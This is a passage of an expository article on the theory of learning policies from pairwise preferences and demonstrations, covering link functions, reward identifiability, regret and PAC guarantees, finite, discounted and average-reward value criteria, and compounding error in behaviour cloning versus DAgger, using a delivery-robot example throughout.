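# Learning policies from pairwise preferences: value guarantees in finite and infinite horizons

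## Policies, experts and pairwise comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from answers to the question "which of these two is better?". In ordinary reinforcement learning, it instead receives a number, the reward, after each action. This suits a board game, where the rules determine who has won, but it suits a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg much less well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is not clear how to write a suitable reward for such tasks as a function of the robot's sensors. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, and they can often show the robot how to make one. Learning from such demonstrations is called imitation learning. For both kinds of teaching, the theory concerns how much worse the learned behaviour can be than the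 expert's, or than the best behaviour possible.

### The decision problem

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function. For example, a robot might carry parcels around an office building. Its state records its location, its charge and the parcels it holds. Its actions are to drive to a neighbouring spot, call the lift, wait or charge. If it calls the lift, the doors open with probability 0.8, and otherwise it is still in the lobby one step later. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward is a number for each step, high for a delivered parcel and low for a scratched door frame. In preference-based learning,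 the reward exists but the learner never observes it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use this hidden reward to define the best policy, which the algorithm then has to find.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. If the task has a finite horizon H, the run stops after H steps and counts as one episode. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) instead uses infinite trajectories. A segment is a finite piece of a longer trajectory.

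A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it picks one action with certainty and random if it assigns probabilities to several. Policies also differ in the information they use. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A step-dependent policy also depends on the current step, so the robot can ignore its charger when three steps remain. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, such as the lift jamming twice this morning. Each class contains the one before it, and the storage a policy needs rises steeply from one class to the next. With 20 states and 4 actions, a deterministic stationary policy is a table of 20 entries. A deterministic step-dependent policy over 50 steps needs 1,000 entries. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for every possible past, and there can be about 2 × 10²⁰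 possible pasts after ten steps.

When a reward function defines the goal, some policy without memory does as well as the best history-dependent one. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, regard this fact as the bridge between the theory of reinforcement learning and its practice, because it justifies engineers in building simple policies. A policy without memory may still depend on the time step, which some authors include in the state. Xu and colleagues, for instance, assume that each state can occur at only one step of the episode, so the state alone determines the time step.

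### Four kinds of feedback

The oldest way to teach a policy is to demonstrate actions. A caretaker steers the robot through n deliveries by remote control, and the learner receives a record of the action the caretaker took in each state. The policy behind these choices is called the expert policy. It may belong to a person or an existing program, and it need not be good. In an interactive version, such as the 2011 algorithm DAgger, the learner acts and the expert names the action it would have taken in the states the learner reaches. Demonstrations don't show how much better the chosen action was than the others. They also require an expert who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which few people could steer.

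Comparing two actions at one state requires less from the expert. When the robot is in the lobby, for example, the expert only has to say whether it should take the lift or the ramp. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, model the answer as a comparison of two futures. The robot takes the lift in one and the ramp in the other, and in both the expert drives for the rest of the episode. The expert tends to prefer the future with the higher expected total reward, so the answer depends on the expert's own skill. A caretaker who regularly gets stuck at the top of the ramp will favour the lift, even if a better driver would do better with the ramp.

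Comparing whole trajectories requires no expert policy. The learner completes two delivery rounds and shows both to a person, called a labeler, who picks the one that earned more reward. This person does not need to be able to drive the robot. But the labeler judges what happened, which depends partly on luck, so a sensible route on which the lift jammed may lose to a poor route on which everything went smoothly.

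Whole rounds take a long time to watch, so Christiano and colleagues showed their labelers segments, as video clips one to two seconds long. The labelers were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them. The two clips generally began in different states, because the experimenters did not assume that they could reset the system to a chosen state. For the delivery robot, a labeler might have to compare ten seconds in a clear corridor with ten seconds in a crowded loading bay. The comparison then relies on the labeler to allow for the crowd when judging the driving.

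A program can replace the human labeler when the experimenter knows the true reward. Christiano and colleagues ran tests with such a program, a synthetic oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher reward. The proofs require a judge that errs according to a fixed rule, a middle case between this perfect oracle and a real person.

### From score differences to probabilities

That rule is the link function, written φ. Let d be the score of the first option minus the score of the second, where the score is the total reward of a trajectory or segment or, for an action, the expected total reward from that point on. The link function turns the difference into a probability:

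P(first option preferred) = φ(d), with φ(d) + φ(−d) = 1.

The condition on the right ensures that the two options' chances of winning add up to 1. It also forces φ(0) = ½, so two options with equal totals are equally likely to be chosen. The most common choice is the logistic function φ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Suppose the ramp route earns a total of 6 and the lift route a total of 5. Then d = 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the labeler chooses the ramp with probability φ(1) = 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' points to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

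The value 0.73 is specific to this link. Sekhari and colleagues also allow the linear link φ(d) = (1 + d)/2 for differences between −1 and 1, which gives a probability of 1 when the difference is 1. Skalse and colleagues multiply the difference by a constant β before applying the logistic function. A difference of 1 then yields 0.95 with β = 3 and 0.52, hardly better than guessing, with β = 0.1. None of these links fits real people exactly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the case, which lowers 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps the probability from exceeding 0.95. All of these models are also based on the assumption that a single score determines the probability of every answer, which is false when preferences are cyclic.

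### What comparisons leave open

Only the difference d enters the formula, so totals of 106 and 105 produce the same answers as totals of 6 and 5, and it is impossible to distinguish the two cases from any number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues stress that this is a practical problem, because standard methods such as Q-learning estimate the absolute score of each action, and no unbiased estimate of that score is available here. It matters less for the guarantees, because the value gap (the value of the expert's or the best policy minus that of the learned one) is also a difference, so a constant added to both values cancels.

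Rewards for single steps are harder to determine than totals. Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined after infinitely many Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole, endless trajectories. Each later reward is multiplied once more by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. If each state is assigned a number Φ(s), equal for all starting states, and γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) is added to the reward at every step, the additions cancel over the whole trajectory except for −Φ(starting state). Every trajectory's score then changes by the same amount, so the comparison probabilities do not change. Such comparisons therefore cannot show whether the robot is rewarded along the way or on arrival.

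Comparisons of segments reveal more. Skalse and colleagues proved that they determine the reward of every possible step exactly if they cover segments of every length, including a single step compared with an empty segment. In practice, nobody asks people to compare a clip with an empty one. When all clips have equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward raises both sides equally, so it does not change the comparison. Christiano and colleagues set this constant by normalizing their learned rewards to an average of zero. The choice of constant is harmless if every episode lasts H steps. But if the episode ends when the robot delivers its parcel, adding a positive constant to each step would reward the robot for taking longer.

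A perfect judge reveals only which of two scores is higher, while a judge who sometimes errs also reveals how far apart they are, through the frequency of the errors. For example, 731 wins in 1,000 answers correspond to a difference of log(731/269), or 1.0. The order alone can mislead when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but loses nine out of ten comparisons, even with a perfect judge.

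Skalse and colleagues warn that this gain depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and a short calculation supports the second point. With 1,000 answers, the standard error on a true difference of 1 is about 0.07. When the true difference is 6, the labeler errs only two or three times in the thousand, so it is clear which option is better, but the standard error on the size of the difference rises to about 0.6.

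### Two forms of guarantee

Suppose the learner plays T episodes and may change its policy after each. Its regret is the sum of the value gaps over all T episodes. A bound on regret limits the total value lost during learning. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero. A regret of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes means an average gap of 0.1.

The other form of guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). After a stated number of episodes or comparisons, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value gap is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability accounts for all sources of chance, including the lift doors, the labeler's mistakes and the algorithm's own random choices. Xu and colleagues count steps and comparisons separately in this guarantee because human answers usually cost more than robot time. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann,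 Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses a related version in which the algorithm keeps playing and the bound limits the number of episodes with a gap above ε.

Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends a PAC guarantee where mistakes are serious, as in clinical trials, and a regret guarantee where the learner will act for a long time and occasional errors are tolerable. But a PAC guarantee about the final policy does not limit the harm done in the episodes before it, which is much of what patients in a trial would care about.

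Each form of guarantee can be only partly converted into the other. If an algorithm has at most C/ε² episodes with a gap above ε, and no gap exceeds H, its regret over T episodes is at most HC/ε² + εT. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of order T^(2/3), whereas the best regret algorithms achieve order √T. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, these are 10,000 and 1,000. Dann and colleagues showed that this loss is unavoidable, and that an algorithm with small regret may still have a gap above ε in infinitely many episodes. They proposed a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes with a gap above ε for every ε at once and implies both of the other guarantees.

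### Expert or best policy

Either guarantee requires a comparator, the policy whose value sets the standard. Sekhari and colleagues measure regret against the expert, while Xu and colleagues and Dann and colleagues measure against the best policy. Suppose the best policy for the delivery robot is worth 9, the caretaker's 7 and the learned one 7.5. The value gap is 1.5 against the best policy and −0.5 against the caretaker. Negative gaps can occur in the setting of Sekhari and colleagues because the learner can discover which action leads to the best future if the expert drives from then on, even at states where the expert would choose differently. The learner can therefore outperform a mediocre expert. DAgger has no such guarantee, because it copies the expert's actions, including the mistakes.

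The two comparators are equivalent when the expert's value equals the best achievable value from the starting states. This can happen even if the expert's policy differs from the textbook optimum, since two routes may be equally good. Otherwise, a guarantee against the expert becomes a guarantee against the best policy only after adding the expert's shortfall, which is 2 points in the example. More demonstration data will not reduce that shortfall.

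### Why the horizon matters

Most published guarantees for learning from preferences assume that the task ends at a known step. Colaço Carr and colleagues list six earlier lines of work on reinforcement learning with pairwise preferences, dated 2015 to 2026, all with a finite horizon. Skalse and colleagues study endless tasks, but their results cover what can be inferred about the reward from the data and do not bound a learned policy's value. Many real tasks have no fixed end. A conversation with a language model does not restart after a set number of turns, and a delivery robot may work continuously.

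Several of the definitions above do not apply to such a robot. It never completes a trajectory, so a labeler can compare only actions or segments. Regret cannot be summed over episodes because there are none. A step-dependent policy would need an infinitely large table. The total reward can grow without bound under both good and bad policies, so the value of a policy also needs a different definition.

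## Three definitions of a policy's value

A policy's value is its expected score. Researchers define the score as the total reward in an episode, the total reward over an endless run with later rewards counting for less, or the average reward per step. By convention, each reward lies between 0 and 1.

A small version of the delivery task illustrates the definitions. The robot starts at a depot and can deliver either a small parcel or a large one. Delivering the small parcel and returning to the depot takes one step and earns 0.3. Delivering the large parcel takes two steps, earning 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

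### The sum over an episode

Let the steps of an episode run from 1 to H. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value V_h(s) of a policy π as the total reward it can expect from step h to the end if it is in state s at step h:

V_h(s) = E[r_h + r_(h+1) + … + r_H | state s at step h].

E stands for the expectation over everything random, such as the lift doors. The function Q_h(s, a) is the same expected total when the robot first takes action a, regardless of what π recommends, and then follows π. In the model of Sekhari and colleagues, a caretaker who prefers the lift to the ramp is comparing two Q-values, where π is the caretaker's own way of driving. The difference Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s) is the advantage of action a. If it is positive, taking a once and then following π gives a higher expected total than following π throughout.

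The two functions satisfy a recursion:

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_(h+1)(s′)

V_h(s) = Σ π_h(a | s) · Q_h(s, a)

The first sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities, and the second over the actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses them. No rewards remain after the last step, so V_(H+1) = 0, and the calculation works backwards from there. At step h, H − h + 1 rewards remain, each between 0 and 1, so the value of a whole episode lies between 0 and H.

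Replacing the average over actions in the second line with the maximum gives the best policy. When the robot is at the depot with one step left, it should take a small parcel for 0.3, since it has no time to deliver a large one. With two steps left, a large parcel earns 1 and two small ones earn only 0.6. With three left, one of each earns 1.3 in either order, and with four left, two large parcels earn 2. The best policy therefore depends on the time remaining. Over five steps it earns 2.3, compared with 2 for always taking large parcels and 1.5 for always taking small ones.

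In finite-horizon problems, an optimal policy generally has to depend on the time step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a basketball player, for whom a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

### The discounted sum

For an endless task, the discounted value applies the discount factor γ to the sum:

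V(s) = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … | start in s].

If every reward equals 1, the discounted sum is a geometric series equal to 1/(1−γ), so the value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The upper limit is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It is also the effective horizon, although later rewards still count, and with γ = 0.9 about 35% of the total weight falls on steps after the tenth.

The recursion resembles the one for episodes, but the step numbers are gone:

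Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a).

The same function V now appears on both sides, because an endless run is still endless after one step. There is no last step to work backwards from, so one can instead start with any guess for the Q-values and apply the recursion repeatedly, taking the maximum over actions if the aim is to find the best policy. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This makes the recursion a contraction, which guarantees that it has exactly one solution. Chi and colleagues bound the number of rounds needed by 1/(1−γ) times the logarithm of the ratio of the initial error to the permitted error. With γ = 0.9, reducing an error of 10 to 0.1 takes at most 47 rounds. With γ = 0.99, the initial error may be 100, and reducing it to 0.1 takes at most 691.

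If the task has finitely many states and actions, and neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities change over time, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. The robot faces the same decision problem each time it returns to the depot, so the same choice remains optimal. Which choice is best depends on γ. Taking only small parcels is worth 0.3/(1−γ), and taking only large ones is worth γ/(1−γ²). The large parcels are better when γ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that, the small parcels are better because discounting the large reward by one step outweighs its greater size.

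In some tasks, γ describes a real feature of the world. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if a run ends after each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the robot does, the expected total reward until the end equals the discounted value. A γ of 0.99 would then mean a 1% chance per step that somebody switches the robot off. This reading fails if the risk depends on the robot's behaviour, for instance if the robot is more likely to break down on the ramp. In finance, γ can represent interest. In many other tasks, the designer introduces γ only to keep the sum finite.

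### The average reward per step

The third criterion uses neither an end nor a discount factor. It is the reward per step in the long run:

J(s) = limit of (1/m) · E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(m−1) | start in s] as m, the number of steps, grows without bound.

An average of numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1. In the depot task, J is 0.5 for large parcels and 0.3 for small ones.

The limit may not exist. Suppose a robot works for 1 step, rests for 2, works for 4, rests for 8 and so on, earning 1 for each step of work. Its average reward so far falls to 1/3 by the end of every rest and rises to about 2/3 by the end of every spell of work, so it never converges. *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs* (Hong, Chae and colleagues, 2024) uses the lower limit in its definition, which would give this robot 1/3. Colaço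 Carr and colleagues compare only policies for which the long-run frequency of every state-action pair exists.

The robot in this example has to count steps. A stationary policy does not, and in a task with finitely many states its long-run average always exists, though it can depend on the starting state. A stationary policy eventually enters a recurrent class, which is a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state. The states it visits only before entering that class are transient. If a policy has two recurrent classes, such as the east and west wings of a building with a one-way door to each, its average can depend on which wing the robot ends up in.

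A task is unichain if every deterministic stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with transient states. Each stationary policy then has the same average from every starting state. This condition is strict. For example, if a robot in an ordinary office building can wait wherever it is, the policy of always waiting makes each location its own recurrent class, so the robot's task is not unichain.

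Weaker conditions are enough if only the best achievable average has to be independent of the starting state. Wu, Zhou and Gu (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs*, assume that from any state the robot can reach any other in a finite expected number of steps under some policy. The office building meets this condition as long as the robot can get everywhere and back. Hong and colleagues make the weaker assumption that an optimality equation for the average has a solution with one value of J for all states. Learning requires some assumption of this kind. Regret here is the best average multiplied by the number of steps, minus the reward collected. If the learner enters a state from which it cannot return, it may lose a fixed amount at every later step, and no algorithm can then prevent its regret from growing in proportion to the number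 of steps.

When an average-optimal policy exists, it need not be unique, and some of the candidates can be very wasteful. Suppose one robot earns 0.2 per step from the beginning, while another idles for a thousand steps and then does the same. Both have an average of 0.2. The relative value, or bias, records the difference. It is the total amount by which the rewards exceed the long-run average:

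v(s) = E[(r_0 − J) + (r_1 − J) + (r_2 − J) + … | start in s].

The first robot has a relative value of 0, and the second has one of −200. Among policies with the same average, we can therefore choose the policy with the highest relative value.

For this sum to converge, a unichain task must also be aperiodic. The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps after which the policy can return to it, and a recurrent class is aperiodic if its states have period 1. A robot that always takes large parcels is back at the depot after 2, 4, 6 steps and so on, so the period is 2. Its rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 average 0.5, but the sum above keeps alternating between −0.5 and 0. If deliveries sometimes took one step longer, the period would be 1 and the sum would converge.

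Relative values take the place of V in the recursion for the average:

J + v(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)].

For the robot with large parcels, this gives 0.5 + v(depot) = 0 + v(on the way), so being halfway through a delivery is worth 0.5 more than standing at the depot. The recursion determines only differences between values, because it still holds after adding the same constant to every v. The recursion also holds for periodic policies if v is defined as a solution of the equation instead of as the sum.

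The span is the largest difference in relative value between two states. It measures how much a bad starting state can reduce the total reward, and it often appears in guarantees for the average criterion where H or 1/(1−γ) would appear for the other criteria. For example, the regret bound that Hong and colleagues prove is proportional to the span of the best policy's relative values. With rewards between 0 and 1, this span is at most the diameter of the task, which is the expected number of steps, by the quickest route, between the two states that are hardest to connect.

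### Occupancy measures

All three criteria add up expected rewards, and they differ only in the weight they give to each step. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability that the policy is at that pair at step t multiplied by the reward there. One can therefore collect the weights first and bring in the rewards afterwards. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the weighted sum of the probabilities of being at the pair (s, a):

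- for an episode, the probabilities at steps 1 to H, each with weight 1;
- for the discounted value, the probabilities at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on;
- for the average, the limit of the mean probability over the first m steps.

In each case, the value from the given starting distribution is

value = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a),

summed over all pairs. The value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. The entries of x add up to H, 1/(1−γ) and 1 respectively. Chi and colleagues multiply the discounted version by 1−γ so that it becomes a probability distribution, and then the factor 1/(1−γ) has to stand in front of the sum. If the rewards of an episode differ from step to step, each step needs its own measure.

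For the robot that always takes large parcels, the two relevant pairs are "at the depot, taking a parcel" with reward 0 and "on the way, delivering it" with reward 1. Over five steps, the robot visits the first pair three times and the second twice, so the value is 2. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visit counts are 5.26 and 4.74, so the value is 4.74. In the long run, each pair accounts for half of the steps, so the average reward is 0.5.

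A policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure but generally not in its action probabilities. If the robot tosses a coin once at the start and then takes either large or small parcels forever, its expected average reward is 0.4 per step, midway between 0.5 and 0.3. If it tosses the coin every time it is at the depot, it earns an average of 0.65 per decision, and each decision takes an average of 1.5 steps, so it earns about 0.43 per step.

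This way of writing the value is useful when the reward is hidden. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function on state-action pairs, so a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure achieves the expert's value without knowing the reward function.

It also explains why stationary policies suffice for the average in a unichain task. Colaço Carr and colleagues recall the standard result that every occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy is also the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. In each state, this stationary policy chooses actions with the same frequencies as the original policy. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set whose corners belong to deterministic stationary policies. A linear function on such a set reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic stationary policy is optimal even among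 history-dependent policies that have an occupancy measure.

### One pair of policies under all three criteria

Suppose the robot must first choose between two buildings and can never leave the one it enters. Policy A picks a building with a backlog of parcels, where it earns 1 on each of the first 10 steps and nothing afterwards. Policy B picks a building with a trickle of parcels, where it earns 0.2 per step forever.

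| Criterion | Value of A | Value of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode, H = 20 | 10 | 4 | A |
| Episode, H = 50 | 10 | 10 | equal |
| Episode, H = 100 | 10 | 20 | B |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 6.5 | 2 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 20 | B |
| Average per step | 0 | 0.2 | B |

The discounted value of A is (1−γ¹⁰)/(1−γ) and that of B is 0.2/(1−γ). They are equal when γ¹⁰ = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.978, an effective horizon of about 45 steps. For any larger γ, B has the higher value.

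Dewanto and Gallagher describe David Blackwell's (1962) expansion, which relates the two infinite-horizon criteria. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value gets closer to J/(1−γ) + v, the average multiplied by the effective horizon plus the relative value. Policy A has J = 0 and v = 10, because its ten early rewards are all it receives above its long-run average of zero. Policy B has J = 0.2 and v = 0. With a short effective horizon, A's 10 can outweigh B's steady rewards, but as 1/(1−γ) grows, the first term dominates and B has the higher value. The average criterion keeps only this term. B is Blackwell optimal, meaning that it is optimal for every γ above some threshold. Every finite task has at least one such policy.

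Suppose a caretaker demonstrates policy A and the learner ends up with policy B. Over an episode of 20 steps, A is optimal and B falls short by 6, but over 100 steps B is ahead by 10. "As good as the expert" therefore has no meaning without a fixed criterion, including the value of H or γ. If the caretaker was planning for a short shift and the robot is to work for years, a learner that copies the caretaker's policy perfectly will still do badly.

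The significance of a value gap also depends on the criterion. Over an episode of 100 steps, a gap of 1 is an average loss of 0.01 per step. Under the discounted criterion with γ = 0.99, it is an equally small fraction of the possible range. Under the average criterion, a gap of 1 means that the expert earns the maximum reward at practically every step and the learner earns practically nothing.

### Average or discounted value in endless tasks

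Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue in chapter 10 of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that average reward should be the default for endless tasks. According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, their argument is that the definition of the problem should not include γ. If the robot works for ever, it is hard to say why a parcel delivered on Monday should count for more than the same parcel delivered on Tuesday.

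A short calculation in the textbook strengthens the case. Let p(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s in the long run, and average the discounted recursion over these shares. The left side becomes Σ p(s)·V(s). The right side becomes J plus γ times the same sum, since one more step leaves the long-run shares as they were. It follows that

Σ p(s) · V(s) = J/(1−γ).

If we judge each policy by its discounted value, averaged over the states it visits in the long run, every discount factor γ gives the same ranking as average reward, because γ only changes the scale of the values.

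This matters most in tasks with too many states for a table, where the learner must represent its policy or values with a formula of limited flexibility, a method called function approximation. With a table, some policy is best in every state under the discounted criterion, so the designer doesn't have to weigh one state against another, but with a formula, raising the value of one state may lower the value of another. According to lecture slides from UT Austin on the chapter, the theorem guaranteeing steady improvement no longer holds in this case. The designer then needs a single number for each policy, and weighting the states by how often the policy visits them gives the average criterion again.

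Discounting can still matter despite this equation, depending on where one starts counting. In the long run, policy A is in an empty building, so it scores 0 by this measure for every γ. Measured from the start with γ = 0.9, it beats B by 6.5 to 2. Someone who cares about the first ten steps will want to measure from the start.

The discounted value's main advantage is that it is always well defined. With bounded rewards, the series converges for every policy and task, including history-dependent policies and tasks that aren't unichain. Dewanto and Gallagher stress how convenient this is for a learner, which doesn't know the transition probabilities and so cannot check how many recurrent classes a policy has. The recursion for the average is also not a contraction, and repeating it may never converge. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) adds that a small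 change in a policy can change its average drastically. For instance, if a robot that earns 1 per step forever begins to stray into a dead end without rewards with probability 0.0001 per step, its average falls from 1 to 0, while its discounted value with γ = 0.99 falls only from 100 to about 99.

The average also cannot distinguish between policies that finish a task, if one models the end as a state in which the robot stays forever and earns nothing. All such policies have an average of 0, however well they did before finishing. The discounted value still ranks them, although the ranking may depend on γ. Dewanto and Gallagher found γ hard to choose because a low γ can favour the wrong policy, a high γ slows learning, and the threshold above which the optimal policy stops changing is hard to determine.

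Colaço Carr and colleagues mention that any task can be made unichain and aperiodic by adding a small probability of returning to the starting distribution at every step. But this brings back discounting, because if the restart probability is 1−γ, the new long-run average is exactly 1−γ times the old discounted value. With a restart probability of 0.1, policy A earns 0.65 per step and B earns only 0.2, so A is now the better policy on the average criterion.

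## Approaching an expert's value from demonstrations

A learner that imitates an expert will sometimes choose a different action. If the expert took over again immediately afterwards, the value lost would be the negative of the expert's advantage for that action. But the learner carries on by itself, perhaps into states the expert has never visited, and makes further mistakes there. The performance difference lemma accounts for all of this exactly by expressing the value gap between two policies as a sum of advantages along the states that one of them visits.

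### The performance difference lemma

Let V^E and Q^E be the expert's value functions, and let the learner play an episode with states s_1, …, s_H, actions a_1, …, a_H and rewards r_1, …, r_H. At each step h, take V^E_h(s_h), which is what the expert could expect from here. Subtract r_h + V^E_(h+1)(s_(h+1)), the reward the learner has just received plus what the expert could expect from the next state. Then add up these differences over the episode. Every V^E except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and V^E_(H+1) is zero, so the sum is

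V^E_1(s_1) − (r_1 + … + r_H).

Its expectation is the expert's value minus the learner's. The quantity r_h + V^E_(h+1)(s_(h+1)) has the expectation Q^E_h(s_h, a_h), by the recursion for Q. It follows that

value gap = Σ E_learner[V^E_h(s_h) − Q^E_h(s_h, a_h)],

where the sum runs over the steps and E_learner means that the learner is driving. In a discounted task, step t has the weight γ^t, and we subtract r_t + γV^E(s_(t+1)) from V^E(s_t). The same terms cancel, the remainder γ^m·V^E(s_m) vanishes as m grows, and

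value gap = Σ γ^t · E_learner[V^E(s_t) − Q^E(s_t, a_t)].

The depot task provides a check. Suppose the expert always takes large parcels, the learner always takes small ones, and γ = 0.9. The expert's value at the depot is 4.737. Taking one small parcel and then large ones forever is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 4.737 = 4.563, so each small parcel lowers the value by 0.174. The weights add up to 10, so the gap is 1.74, which agrees with the direct calculation, 4.737 − 3.

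The derivation never used the fact that one of the policies belongs to an expert, so the two can change places:

value gap = Σ E_expert[Q^L_h(s_h, a_h) − V^L_h(s_h)].

Here the expert's policy generates the trajectories, and V^L and Q^L are the learner's value functions. Demonstrations show the expert's states, but the learner's value functions change whenever its policy does. The other version needs only the expert's value functions, which are fixed, but its states have to be collected by running the learner's policy. Most of the results below depend on which of the two versions a method can use. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) adds that the policy generating the trajectories may be history-dependent, which is useful because human demonstrators' policies often are.

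### Compounding error

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the clone, in the states the expert visits, differs from it with probability ε per step on average. In the version of the lemma with the expert's states, a step on which the clone agrees contributes nothing, and a step on which it differs contributes at most H, the most an episode can earn. The expected number of differing steps is Hε, so

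value gap ≤ H · Hε = H²ε.

Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, attribute this bound to a 2010 paper by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1000, the bound equals 1000. No episode's total reward can exceed that, so the bound gives no guarantee for a clone that is right 99.9% of the time.

The bound is only slightly pessimistic. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step that ends in a certain corridor. The expert stays in the corridor for all 1000 steps and earns 1000. The clone turns into a side room with probability 0.001 per step. The expert would drive straight out, but no demonstration shows the side room, and the clone stays there for the rest of the episode. The clone earns about 632 on average, so the gap is about 368. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, recall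 that Ross and Bagnell found tasks with only three states in which the gap grows like H²ε.

DAgger, by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell, supplies the missing demonstrations by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches. The learner then retrains on all the labels collected so far. The procedure runs in rounds because retraining changes the learner's policy and therefore the states it visits.

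Let ε now be the error rate in the learner's own states. The version of the lemma with the learner's states applies, and in it an error costs only what the expert would lose by making the same error once and then driving on. If this is never more than μ, then

value gap ≤ μHε.

Foster and colleagues call μ the recoverability parameter. In the corridor, μ is 1, because the expert would lose one step and drive out. The gap is then 1000 × 0.001 = 1, instead of 368.

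This improvement depends entirely on μ. If the door of the side room locks behind the robot, a wrong turn early in the episode reduces its total reward by almost H, and μHε is again of order H²ε. A gap of order Hε is only possible in tasks where an expert could recover from most mistakes.

The same argument gives the discounted bounds. Let ε be the error rate with step t weighted by (1−γ)γ^t. A deviation loses at most 1/(1−γ), and the weights in the lemma also add up to 1/(1−γ), so the gap is at most ε/(1−γ)² for the clone and με/(1−γ) for a learner with corrections. With γ = 0.999, ε = 0.001 and μ = 1, these bounds are 1000 and 1. As before, no policy can earn more than 1000. The clone's discounted gap in the corridor task is about 500.

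The clone does even worse under the average criterion. Like any robot that can stray into a dead end, it averages 0 in the long run, however small ε is, while the expert averages 1. A learner that has the same error rate but can get out of the dead end averages 0.999. A low error rate in the expert's states therefore guarantees nothing about the long-run average.

Corrections take up the expert's time, and DAgger requests one in every state of every round. Judah and colleagues let the learner choose which states to ask about. They build on forward training, another algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, which learns a separate rule for each step. It trains the first rule on starting states and each later rule on the states that the earlier rules lead to. The worst-case gap is again H²ε, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 over 1000 steps requires an error rate of one in a million at each step. Ordinary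 supervised learning needs about a million labels per step for this, or a billion in total. Active learning, where the program chooses which examples to have labelled, often needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of one over the error rate, about 14 per step or 14,000 in total. These figures leave out constants and the complexity of the policy class, and the learner needs a simulator that can produce the states. Forward training is also unsuitable for an endless task, because it has no rule for any step beyond the last one it trained.

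### Cloning with log loss

For years, the factor H between cloning and DAgger was the main theoretical argument for interactive experts. Foster and colleagues showed that analysing whole trajectories instead of single steps removes this factor for many policy classes. They consider a finite class Π of candidate policies that contains the expert's, and assume that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. For example, R equals H if the robot can receive a reward of 1 on every step, and 1 if it receives only a single reward at the end.

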